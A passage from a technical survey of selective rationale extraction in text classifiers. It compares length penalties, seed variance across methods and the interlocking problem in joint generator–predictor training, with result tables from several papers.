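Paranjape and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales using overlap F1. They counted a selected passage as matching a human one if at least a tenth of the words across the two passages appeared in both. *FiD-Ex* (2020), which presents a model that extracts rationales with human supervision, sets this threshold at one half and notes that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

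The scores below are for the test sets. The first column shows results with the full text as the rationale, and the last shows those for a variant trained with some human highlights.

| Dataset | Full text | No length penalty | Count penalty above $\pi$ | KL penalty | With 25% of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 36.2 | 35.5 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
| MultiRC | 29.2 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
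| Movies | 47.3 | 37.9 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ | 15.0 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 9.7 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| BeerAdvocate | 37.8 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 52.3 | – |

The KL penalty beats the count penalty on all six datasets. Paranjape and colleagues report relative improvements of 5 to 80%, but the improvement on FEVER is just over 1%. The largest relative gain is on BoolQ, where the generator selected very few sentences during training under the count penalty. Part of the advantage may therefore come from avoiding nearly empty rationales. If so, any method that keeps the rate near the target might do as well.

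Selecting the whole text scores higher than the KL penalty on MultiRC and Movies. Paranjape and colleagues attribute this to low precision, with too many of the selected sentences lying outside the highlights. The Movies rationales are also long, at about 14 sentences for a 36-sentence review (40%).

Even when Paranjape and colleagues did not train on human highlights, they used them to choose $\pi$ and other settings, based on the overlap score on the development sets. For BeerAdvocate, only the test reviews have highlights, so they tuned on the same reviews they used for the final score. The score of 52.3 is therefore likely too high.

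*Why do you think that?* (2020) suggests that the bottleneck model had much room for improvement on FEVER. Its model, which also trains without human highlights, bases the prediction on a single sentence and reached an overlap F1 of 75.6. A looser definition of a match is unlikely to explain the higher score, because the threshold of 0.1 is already lenient. With $\pi = 0.1$ and ten sentences, the bottleneck model also selects about one sentence, so it must often have picked the wrong one. The single-sentence model did far worse where the evidence is spread over a long text, scoring 3.2 on Movies. On MultiRC it scored 21.4, but with a spread of 15.1 between runs.

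Paranjape and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. The model classified a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, based on sentences that praised the first film and one that sarcastically called the sequel "magical". On FEVER, it classified the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking as supported by an article that mentions forced labour. A penalty on the share of sentences selected can't fix either mistake, because both depend on what the sentences mean.

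### Training with a quarter of the human highlights

The semi-supervised variant uses human highlights for 25% of the training texts. For those texts, with $\hat{m}_j = 1$ if annotators marked sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] - \gamma \sum_j \hat{m}_j \log p_j.$$

The second term replaces the KL penalty. If annotators marked a sentence and the generator keeps it with probability 0.6, the term adds 0.51 at $\gamma = 1$. The other 75% of the texts contribute only the prediction error.

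As printed, the formula doesn't penalise keeping sentences that annotators left unmarked, so a generator that keeps every sentence would minimise the second term. The slides for the conference talk, *Information Bottleneck for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020), describe this term as the cross-entropy between the predicted and human masks. Cross-entropy usually also includes $-(1 - \hat{m}_j)\log(1 - p_j)$, which would add 2.30 for an unmarked sentence with a keep-probability of 0.9. Whichever form the experiments used, the top-$\pi$ rule limited the rationale's length at test time.

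Agreement rose by 30 points on MultiRC, 21 on FEVER and 16 on BoolQ, far more than the choice between the two penalties had changed it. It rose by about 4 points on Movies and 3 on Evidence Inference. The Evidence Inference articles were too long for BERT, and the automatically chosen excerpts contained the highlighted evidence only 51.8% of the time, so even a better selector would have missed it in the rest. *FiD-Ex* notes that the bottleneck model performs about as well with 25% of the highlights as with all of them.

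Closer agreement with annotators did not make the model more robust. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the bottleneck model and SPECTRA, both rebuilt with BERT, by inserting a misleading sentence into test texts, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. A model that leaves this sentence out of its rationale can't be misled by it. Under the strongest attack, the rationale models often lost less than 10% of their performance, while full-text classifiers lost 11 to 27%. But training the bottleneck model with human highlights made its losses 4 to 10 points larger. The results also depended heavily on the inserted sentence's wording and position.

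### Bottlenecks and length targets since 2025

Recent rationale extractors set the length more directly. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) uses a penalty with a preset selection rate and another that favours coherent phrases. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared distance between the number of selected words and the target number:

$$\Big(\sum_t z_t - n\rho\Big)^2,$$

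where $\rho$ is the target share. Like the KL penalty, this discourages rationales that are too short as well as those that are too long. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't favour guessing. With ten items and a target of two, choosing two particular items with certainty has a penalty of 0. Keeping each item with probability 0.2 has an average penalty of 1.6, because the number of selected items varies from draw to draw.

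Recent work applies the information bottleneck to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *IIB-LPO* (2026) uses the term "rationale compression", but its rationale is text that the model generates, not an excerpt from the input. *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) changes one line of the training code so that the model keeps more randomness at tokens that lead to above-average rewards and less at the others.

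*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) applies Alemi and colleagues' bound to generated reasoning. Its prior is a distribution over reasoning texts that doesn't depend on the question. The penalty is larger for passages that are less probable under this prior, so it depends on the content of the text, as does the term that Paranjape and colleagues dropped. However, the model has access to the complete question when it answers, so information left out of the reasoning can still affect the answer.

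## How much results vary with the random seed and the settings

Training is partly random because new layers start with random parameters, the training texts come in random order, and many of the methods above also sample random masks. A program derives all these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, so researchers can measure the effect of chance by training the same model several times with different seeds. Two studies each did this for several rationale models.

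### REINFORCE and HardKuma with BERT

Jain et al. rebuilt Lei et al.'s REINFORCE model and Bastings et al.'s HardKuma model with BERT or a close variant in both networks, fine-tuning only the top two layers. For REINFORCE, they searched 20 penalty settings and used the one with the best F1 on held-out data. They did not run this search for HardKuma and used the starting values from the original code.

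They then trained with five seeds and cut every rationale to a fixed share of the text. The scores are average macro F1, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Dataset and share kept | Full text | REINFORCE, top-$k$ | REINFORCE, contiguous | HardKuma, top-$k$ | HardKuma, contiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.71 (0.49–0.83) | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) |
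| AgNews, 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | (0.19–0.80) | (0.18–0.78) |
| Evidence Inference, 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.45 (0.40–0.49) |
| Movies, 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.83 (0.80–0.92) | – | – |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.62 (0.62–0.64) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.41 (0.30–0.50) |

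On SST, the REINFORCE model's worst run with the top-$k$ rule scored 0.47, no better than guessing between two classes. That one failed run pulled the average down to 0.74. Another run scored 0.84, so the other three must have averaged about 0.80. On AgNews and MultiRC, the same model's scores varied by only a few points.

On SST, HardKuma's scores were low but varied little between runs, while on AgNews they varied widely. The paper gives AgNews averages of 0.72 and 0.77, but five runs with a minimum of 0.18 and a maximum of 0.78 can average at most 0.66, so either the averages or the extremes are wrong. At least one run collapsed, since 0.18 is a very poor score even with four classes.

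The settings mattered as much as the seed, since many of the 20 that Jain and colleagues tried for REINFORCE made the generator select everything or nothing. A setting may also score best in such a search only because of a lucky seed. The SST run that scored 0.47 used the settings that had scored best in the search. Training the model on human highlights as well made it considerably better on Evidence Inference, but its results still varied between runs.

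### Seven methods with recurrent networks

Guerreiro and Martins compared seven methods using the same bidirectional LSTM encoders, fixed word vectors and five seeds. Four draw random masks: REINFORCE, REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, Gumbel-Softmax and HardKuma. Sparsemax, fusedmax and SPECTRA are deterministic. The researchers tuned all seven methods by hand. They cut the rationales from both REINFORCE versions and Gumbel-Softmax to a fixed length because these models again tended to keep all of the text or none of it.

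The scores are macro F1, except for BeerAdvocate, where they are squared errors and lower is better:

| Method | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Hotels | BeerAdvocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, top-$k$ | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.92 (0.92–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.88) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.018 (0.016–0.020) |
| REINFORCE, contiguous | 0.71 (0.68–0.75) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.65 (0.57–0.73) | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.020 (0.019–0.024) |
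| With baseline, top-$k$ | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.82 (0.72–0.88) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.019 (0.017–0.020) |
| With baseline, contiguous | 0.70 (0.64–0.75) | 0.86 (0.84–0.86) | 0.76 (0.73–0.80) | 0.55 (0.34–0.69) | 0.021 (0.019–0.025) |
| Gumbel-Softmax, top-$k$ | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) | 0.74 (0.71–0.78) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.026 (0.018–0.041) |
| Gumbel-Softmax, contiguous | 0.67 (0.67–0.68) | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | 0.72 (0.72–0.73) | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.043 (0.040–0.048) |
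| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.019 (0.016–0.020) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.93 (0.93–0.93) | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.019 (0.016–0.021) |
| Fusedmax | 0.81 (0.81–0.82) | 0.92 (0.91–0.92) | 0.88 (0.87–0.89) | 0.85 (0.77–0.90) | 0.018 (0.017–0.019) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.017 (0.016–0.019) |

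For HardKuma on AgNews and IMDB, the paper reports averages that fall outside their own ranges. Each average fits the other dataset's range, so the paper may have swapped either the averages or the ranges.

The deterministic methods generally vary less between runs. SPECTRA's classification scores never differ by more than two points, while those of REINFORCE with top-$k$ vary by 16 points on IMDB. Some runs on Hotels scored 0.34. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on a balanced test set with two classes, so the models in these runs had probably learned almost nothing. With top-$k$, the baseline narrowed the range on SST from nine points to four but widened it on Hotels from seven to 30.

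HardKuma uses random masks, but its label scores on SST and Hotels have ranges as narrow as those of the deterministic methods. Guerreiro and Martins also found HardKuma much easier to tune than the REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax models. They suggest that this is mostly because it controls the average rationale length during training and has less noisy gradient estimates than REINFORCE.

### Steady scores with unsteady rationales

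Runs with similar label scores can produce very different rationales. Fusedmax scored 0.81 or 0.82 in every SST run, but one of them kept 14% of the words and another kept all of the words.

HardKuma's results on beer reviews are more worrying. Its selection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, but its squared error never rose above 0.020, close to the average of 0.019 for a full-text classifier. These figures appear to describe the same five runs. If so, a reader could not tell from the squared error that the predictor in one run received almost no text.

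Agreement with human highlights does expose such runs. These are the lowest and highest token F1 over the five seeds:

| Method | BeerAdvocate | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, contiguous | 0.18–0.42 | 0.12–0.15 |
| With baseline, contiguous | 0.37–0.42 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, contiguous | 0.41–0.42 | 0.29–0.48 |
| HardKuma | 0.00–0.90 | 0.37–0.57 |
| Sparsemax | 0.41–0.55 | 0.07–0.31 |
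| Fusedmax | 0.29–0.53 | 0.09–0.31 |
| SPECTRA | 0.56–0.68 | 0.34–0.40 |

HardKuma averaged 0.37 over five runs on beer reviews, so at most two of the runs could have scored near 0.90. Guerreiro and Martins write that its rationales are generally good when the selection doesn't degenerate. The average is consistent with this, but it also means that most of the runs were poor.

Consistent scores can be a bad sign. Under the contiguous rule, three methods have a highest score of exactly 0.42 on beer reviews, and Gumbel-Softmax reaches it with the worst squared error of all. This is possibly because these generators gave every word about the same score. All spans would then tie, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first span would select the opening of the review. Beer reviews tend to describe appearance early, as *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained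 Language Models* notes, so selecting the opening would score fairly well even if the generator had learned nothing.

### The disagreement over HardKuma

On SST, HardKuma scored about 0.60 in the first study and 0.80 in the second. The seed can't explain the difference, because the two sets of five runs don't come close to overlapping. REINFORCE with top-$k$ scored similarly in both studies, with 0.74 and 0.76 on SST and 0.92 both times on AgNews. So the cause must be something that affects HardKuma in particular.

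One possible cause is how the length control was tuned. Guerreiro and Martins tuned the multiplier's settings as well as the model's and report that this had a big impact, while Jain and colleagues did not tune them. Poor settings can explain why Jain and colleagues' HardKuma models drifted towards selecting all of the text or none of it. They can't explain the score of 0.60, because a model that keeps the whole sentence should score close to a full-text classifier.

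The rule for selecting words at test time can complete the explanation. Jain and colleagues kept only three or four words, which makes prediction difficult for a model trained on whole sentences. Guerreiro and Martins avoided this problem by using each gate's most probable outcome. They report no scores for their HardKuma models with a three- or four-word limit, so the size of the effect is unknown. The REINFORCE model still scored 0.74 under the same limit, but it had first been tuned in a search over 20 settings.

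The choice of encoder explains less. Jain and colleagues' own method, which trains the two parts separately, scored 0.81 on SST with the same partly frozen BERT and the same number of words. BERT can therefore classify these sentences from three or four words. Jain and colleagues' narrower suspicion, that zeroed word vectors disturb a partly frozen transformer, could still be right. Paranjape and colleagues got good label scores from Kumaraswamy gates with BERT, but they hid sentences by masking attention instead of zeroing vectors, so their result doesn't rule it out.

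The encoder did matter in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, which trained the basic generator–predictor design on beer smell with three encoders. Token F1, which measures agreement with highlights, was 41.8% with one layer of GRU (a recurrent unit similar to the LSTM), 44.9% with three layers and 32.0% with BERT. This is evidence that BERT can make rationales worse, but only by this measure and in a model without HardKuma gates.

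Untuned length control followed by a hard cut most likely explains the gap. Neither group tested HardKuma with BERT, tuned length control and the intended test rule together, which would settle the matter. Until someone does, 0.60 is best understood as the result of using the original settings on a new encoder, and 0.80 as the result of careful tuning.

### Spreads reported in 2025 and 2026

Dai and Goebel trained each of their models with ten seeds. The image models are vision transformers (ViT), which divide a picture into 196 patches, and the generator selects about 15% of them. The text models select about 10% of a film review. The standard deviations are in percentage points:

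| Network and dataset | Accuracy from the rationale | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, IMDB | 91.2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BERT Small, IMDB | 88.1% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| BERT Mini, IMDB | 86.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ViT Base, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ViT Small, CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 5.4 | 0.2 |

On IMDB, selecting words added almost no variation. The spread for BERT Base corresponds to a range of about one point across five runs, since five runs typically span a little over two standard deviations. The range for REINFORCE in the 2021 study was 16 points. The encoder, the gate and the length penalty all changed between the two results, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. On images, the smallest network's results varied 27 times as much with a rationale as with the full picture.

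When ViT Tiny also learned from the rationales and predictions of ViT Base, its standard deviation fell from 5.4 points to 0.3. But all ten runs used the same teacher, a trained copy of ViT Base that was slightly better than average, so the 0.3 doesn't include any variation from changing the teacher.

Results were also far less sensitive to the weight of Dai and Goebel's squared length penalty than to the weight of the penalty in Jain and colleagues' search. For BERT Base, a 500-fold increase in the weight lowered the average selection rate only from 11.2% to 9.0%. Three of the averages for the weakest penalties cover only seven to nine of the ten runs. If the missing runs failed, these averages look better than they should.

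Ruggeri and Signorelli (2025), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, tested how the target selection rate affects agreement with human highlights. They used HateXplain, a set of social media posts with hate speech labels, and five seeds per model. FR shares layers between generator and predictor, MGR has several generators, and MCD and G-RAT each add a part that reads the full text to guide training. The scores are token F1 in percent, with the spread over seeds:

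| Target rate | FR | MGR | MCD | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 ± 14.6 | 28.1 ± 11.0 | 21.2 ± 15.0 | 40.4 ± 3.3 |
| 16% | 27.3 ± 13.4 | 31.6 ± 5.6 | 25.6 ± 7.0 | 38.5 ± 2.3 |
| 22% | 31.2 ± 2.6 | 29.4 ± 4.8 | 27.9 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 1.6 |
| 28% | 29.4 ± 1.3 | 27.0 ± 3.3 | 26.0 ± 0.8 | 32.2 ± 1.0 |

The results of all four models vary less as their rationales get longer. At a target of 10%, the models select about 1.6 words per post, so one wrong word can ruin the rationale. Macro F1 for the labels stayed between 68% and 74% throughout, with a spread of less than three points, and again reflected little of the variation in the rationales.

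The same pattern appears in an artificial task with random strings, where the highlight is a known three-letter sequence. All four models had macro F1 scores above 99% for classification, but MGR's agreement with the highlights was 50.3 ± 11.2%.

### What to ask of a reported score

With only a few runs, it is easy to miss an occasional training failure. If a model fails in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing no failure is 80% with one run, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Liu and colleagues used one fixed seed for all their text experiments. They argue that 12 combinations of dataset and selection rate are enough to rule out luck, and their change to the training of the basic model raised token F1 in all 12. That is decent evidence that the change helps, but not that any particular gain is real, especially the smallest, which was 0.9 points.

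Their experiments on graphs, where training was less stable, used five seeds. On one dataset, the change raised F1 from 36.4% to 40.0%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5 points. The gain is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Comparisons also depend on how much tuning each model received. For *Breaking Free from MMI*, the researchers tuned the basic model by hand and reused its settings for their new method, which if anything favours the basic model. Tuning can also favour the new model. Ruggeri and Signorelli report that their own model, which they train by genetic search, leads G-RAT by 6.5 points on HateXplain. In that comparison G-RAT had a target rate of 22%, although the merged human highlights cover only 12% of a post on average. At a target of 10%, G-RAT comes within 2.2 points.

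The selection rate can affect a score more than the choice of method does. For the basic model on beer appearance, Liu and colleagues report a token F1 of 48.8% when it keeps about 10% of the text, 72.1% at 20% and 65.7% at 30%. Their change to the training added 4 to 9 points at these rates. The fusedmax runs on SST show that an average rate isn't enough, so a paper should also report the spread of the rate.

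Published scores for the same model may not be comparable, even at the same rate. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* quotes a token F1 of 23.6% for the basic model on beer appearance at 10%, less than half of Liu and colleagues' figure. It describes its data as the original beer reviews, in which the ratings for different aspects are highly correlated. The gap might be due to a different selection of reviews, tuning or the seed.

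Running more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from a small test set, because every run is tested on the same reviews. Hotels has 200 test reviews, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of reviews alone. Ruggeri and Signorelli left out both the hotel and the beer data because the test sets were small. They also found overlap between the training and test data, and objected that only one person had annotated each text.

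## Why joint training settles on poor rationales

A generator and a predictor that learn together can get stuck on a poor rationale, even with exact gradients. Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021).

An invented example shows how it happens. Suppose every review contains a good span, which says a lot about the label, and a weak span, which says less. The generator selects one of the two, and the predictor can fit only one of them well. These are the accuracies, where guessing gives 0.50:

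| | Predictor fitted to the good span | Predictor fitted to the weak span |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects the good span | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Generator selects the weak span | 0.50 | 0.70 |

If the generator has mostly selected the weak span, the predictor has fitted that span. Switching the generator to the good span would lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50, because the predictor never learned to use it. Refitting the predictor to the good span would also lower accuracy to 0.50 if the generator kept selecting the weak one. Accuracy rises to 0.95 only if both networks change, but each network's gradient is computed with the other held fixed.

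In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The example has two, one for each span. In *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that the problem is which equilibrium training reaches, not whether it converges.

### The shape of the loss

Yu and colleagues trace the trap to the shape of the loss. In their analysis the generator selects one span per text, and $p_i(x)$ is the probability that it selects span $x_i$. For a predictor with parameters $\phi$, the average loss is

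$$L(p, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\sum_i p_i(x)\; \ell\big(y,\ \mathrm{pred}_\phi(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. With a fixed predictor, this is a weighted average of the losses on the individual spans, so it is linear in the probabilities. Now let the predictor adapt fully to whatever the generator does:

$$L^*(p) = \min_\phi L(p, \phi).$$

Yu and colleagues prove that $L^*$ is concave, which means that its curve never runs below the straight line between two of its points. To see why, take two generators $p$ and $p'$, and mix them by using the first with probability $\beta$ and the second otherwise. If $\phi_m$ is the best predictor for the mixture, then

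$$L^*(\beta p + (1-\beta)p') = \beta L(p, \phi_m) + (1-\beta) L(p', \phi_m) \;\ge\; \beta L^*(p) + (1-\beta) L^*(p').$$

The equality follows from linearity. The inequality holds because both generators share $\phi_m$, which can't do better on either one than a predictor optimised for that generator alone.

The invented example has the same shape if we use the error rate as the loss:

| Share of reviews with the good span selected | Error, predictor fitted to the good span | Error, predictor fitted to the weak span | Lower of the two |
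|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The last column rises to a peak at about 31% and then falls. Gradient descent moves downhill from this peak, so a generator that starts at 20% ends at 0%, and one that starts at 40% ends at 100%. At 20%, the predictor has an error of 0.50 on the good span and 0.30 on the weak one. The generator's gradient measures this difference, so it moves the generator toward the weak span, which is the better choice with this predictor. Since the starting point decides the outcome, interlocking could also explain some of the variation between random seeds.

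### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that the predictor adapts fully before each change to the generator, but in practice the two networks take small steps in turn. The loss is also concave in the selection probabilities, not in the generator's parameters, which are what gradient descent updates. The proof extends from single spans to whole masks, and it still holds with a fixed penalty on length, because the expected penalty is linear in the mask probabilities. But a generator that selects each word independently can't set the probability of every mask freely, so its loss need not be concave in the individual word probabilities.

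More importantly, concavity allows a trap but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the predictor in the example could learn each span without getting worse on the other. If the generator selects the good span in a share $s$ of the reviews, the error is $0.05s + 0.30(1-s)$. This is a straight line, which counts as concave, but it has no trap because it falls steadily as $s$ rises to 1. A trap requires that learning one span makes the predictor worse on the other.

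A large predictor may well have the capacity to use both spans but too little training on one of them. If the generator selects the good span in only 5% of reviews, the predictor rarely trains on it, and the generator may stop selecting it before the predictor has learned to use it. The outcome then depends on how fast each network learns, which a theorem about a fully adapted predictor doesn't cover. This explanation fits the finding that a slower predictor often leads to better rationales, which Liu and colleagues turned into a remedy.

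### A second predictor with soft weights

A predictor that receives every span at partial weight trains on all of them. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss of such a predictor once it has fully adapted to the weights is convex in those weights, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. The main condition is that, for a fixed predictor, the loss curves upwards in the weights at least as strongly as the benefit of refitting the predictor grows when the weights change. They concede that this may be impossible to verify in practice.

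They also prove that the loss is convex in a special case, where the predictor is as good as possible and no two word vectors point in the same direction. Convexity rules out poor local minima, but the loss still has no gradient towards the better span. Such a predictor can identify every word whose weight is above zero, however small the weight, so all weightings without exact zeros have the same loss.

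Soft weights have another drawback, since the loss is usually lowest when both spans are partly visible, and the weaker one may even get the larger weight. A2R (short for "attention-to-rationale"), the model that Yu and colleagues propose, therefore combines soft and hard selection. It has three parts:

- The generator gives every word or sentence a weight.
- The soft predictor processes the full text and applies the weights.
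- The hard predictor receives only the items with the largest weights, up to a preset share of the text.

Let $L_{\text{soft}}$ and $L_{\text{hard}}$ be the two predictors' cross-entropy losses, and let $D$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs, a symmetric measure of disagreement that is zero when the outputs are identical. The training objectives are

$$\text{generator and soft predictor: } L_{\text{soft}} + \lambda D, \qquad \text{hard predictor: } L_{\text{hard}} + \lambda D.$$

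The generator learns from the soft predictor and gets no gradient directly from $L_{\text{hard}}$. The divergence penalises weights under which the two predictors disagree. If all the weight is on one span, both predictors can use only that span, so the soft and hard losses are equal at the two ends of the curve. Between the ends, the soft curve is convex and the hard curve is concave. Yu and colleagues expect that a suitable $\lambda$ gives a curve between these two curves that slopes down to the good span, but they support this with a sketch, not a theorem.

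The soft predictor is discarded after training, so the exclusion guarantee still holds for the hard predictor. The theory describes weights on the input, whereas the soft predictor in the experiments applies them to hidden states that already contain context.

They set $\lambda$ to 1 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. Since the soft predictor should be free of interlocking, they also tried raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. This gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

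### Tests that provoke interlocking

To create a poor starting point, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review for 10, 15 or 20 passes before joint training began. That sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, but the task was to predict the rating for smell or palate. Human highlights for these two aspects fall in the first sentence in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. The basic model is their version of the 2016 design:

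| Aspect and passes | Basic: accuracy | Basic: token F1 | Basic: first sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: token F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 82.6% | 61.5% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 69.2% | 10.4% |
| Smell, 15 | 80.4% | 49.3% | 31.2% | 81.8% | 51.7% | 35.7% |
| Smell, 20 | 76.8% | 11.0% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3% | 5.5% | 63.9% | 82.8% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
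| Palate, 15 | 77.1% | 1.3% | 83.1% | 80.9% | 27.7% | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6% | 0.6% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 0.6% | 97.0% |

As the theory predicts, the longer the basic model's predictor trains on the wrong sentence, the more often the generator keeps selecting it. A2R recovers more often but fails in the last test.

Yu and colleagues repeated that test with $\lambda = 0$, so that only the soft predictor guided the generator. Token F1 was 2.2%, and the generator selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews. They suggest that the cause is a saturated predictor rather than interlocking. After 20 passes, the predictor may be so confident that its gradients have nearly vanished, but they didn't test this. The result could equally mean that the conditions for convexity don't hold in a real network.

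In a second test, Yu and colleagues made the first sentence partly predictive of the label. They put a comma or a full stop in front of it, and the choice of mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of the training reviews. At 70%, both models still mostly found the right sentences. At 80%, the basic model almost always selected the first sentence. Its token F1 was 3.4% for smell and 0.6% for palate, compared with 53.2% and 43.5% for A2R, but its accuracy was still 83.3% and 82.0%, within three points of A2R's.

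Interlocking can also start with the generator. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues first trained the generator to keep the first word of a review for one label and drop it for the other, then paired it with an untrained predictor for joint training. On palate reviews, the basic model normally had a token F1 of 65.5% and an accuracy of 90.0%. When the generator's initial choice matched the label 63% of the time, token F1 after joint training was 43.9%. When it matched 76% of the time, token F1 was 8.8%, though accuracy was still 87.6%.

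Ruggeri and Signorelli ran a similar test on four later models, all of which have features meant to prevent such failures. They trained the generator on the misleading task for ten passes. On the hate speech posts of HateXplain, the averages were:

| Model | Token F1, normal start | Token F1, misleading start | Label macro F1, normal start | Label macro F1, misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
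| FR | 31.2% | 7.2% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| MGR | 29.4% | 14.5% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| MCD | 27.9% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 70.9% |
| G-RAT | 36.2% | 34.3% | 73.9% | 73.2% |

G-RAT, which also uses soft attention to guide training, lost the least. This supports the idea behind A2R, although the models differ in other ways. FR did much worse here than in its own paper, where it still had a token F1 of 51.0% on palate after the strongest misleading start. On the artificial strings, its average rose from 54.1% to 58.9%. A bad start therefore doesn't always trap a model, but a model that resists one on one dataset may not do so on another.

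### Interlocking in ordinary training

These tests show that the trap exists, but not how often a normal run falls into it. In ordinary training on beer reviews, Yu and colleagues report these averages for token F1:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 72.8% | 65.9% | 51.0% |
| HardKuma | 71.5% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| A2R | 72.9% | 70.0% | 58.0% |

A2R leads the basic model by 4.1 points on smell and 7.0 on palate, but by only 0.1 on appearance. Yu and colleagues attribute this difference to interlocking, because they observed severe interlocking only for smell and palate. During the first seven passes, the basic model selected remarks about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews for both smell and palate. For palate, it also selected remarks about smell in more than 20% of reviews during the first six passes. This suggests interlocking, but the shares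 apparently fell afterwards, so the model was at least partly able to move away from these poor selections and was not permanently trapped.

On film reviews, where the models select single words, A2R raised token F1 from 24.1% to 34.9%. Its gains were less consistent when Liu and colleagues rebuilt it for the FR paper to select words in beer and hotel reviews. It scored 5.1 points higher than their basic model on beer smell but 8.1 lower on palate. On hotels, it scored 3.7 points higher on service and 1.7 higher on cleanliness but 4.0 lower on location. They were testing a competing method, though they say they tuned all the baselines extensively. Either interlocking was not the main problem in those runs, or the soft predictor didn't fix it.

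### Noise, interlocking and codes

A poor rationale can result from noisy gradients or from interlocking, and it is hard to tell which from the rationale alone. REINFORCE's gradients are noisy but correct on average, so drawing more masks per text helps. With interlocking, the average gradient itself pushes the generator towards the weak span, so drawing more masks only makes it settle there more reliably. In that case, noise can even help by pushing the generator past the peak in the loss.

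For the same reason, deterministic selection doesn't solve the problem. Yu and colleagues argue that with sparsemax, the predictor never trains on sentences with zero weight, so giving them weight again wouldn't lower the generator's loss. A more direct check for poor rationales is to train a new predictor on a different selection, such as the human highlights. If it is clearly more accurate than the original, as in the invented example (0.95 against 0.70), the original pair had settled on a poor rationale.

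The generator can also learn to encode the label in its choice of words, which Brinner and Zarrieß list as a separate problem. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a generator that selects only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate, so this problem, unlike interlocking, can remain even if training reaches the lowest possible loss.

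## Changes to training that aim at better and steadier rationales

When the generator and predictor train together, the generator gets its feedback from a predictor trained only on the generator's selections. Several recent methods change this arrangement. One trains a new predictor for every generator it tries, two use another network to guide the generator, two change the feedback itself, and one stops training the classifier on rationales.

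### Genetic search

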